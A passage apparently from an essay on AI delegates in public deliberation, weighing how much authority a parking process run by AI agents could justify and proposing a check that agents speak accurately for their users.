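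The scale measures power taken from a "unilateral authority", one that can act without meaningful checks. This matters for Lafont's objection because an elected council needs a much stronger justification than an AI company for moving from L1 to L3. Voters could at least take away the council's power at the next election, while the public never had the power that the company gives up.

The evidence from Habermolt and the budget experiments suggests that a parking process run by AI delegates would be hard to defend above L1. Its users would have chosen to join, so representation would be doubtful. Its statements might be too vague to carry out (a failure of substantiveness), and one person could run several agents (a failure of robustness). At L1, the council could still use the arguments and ignore a poor recommendation.

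The framework also needs an addition before anyone uses it for delegates. Ovadya and colleagues consider processes in which people take part directly, and none of the 13 dimensions covers whether an agent speaks accurately for its user or had permission to concede a point. Organisers could test this by showing a random sample of users the result and the main reasons for it, then asking whether they would have let their agent agree to it.
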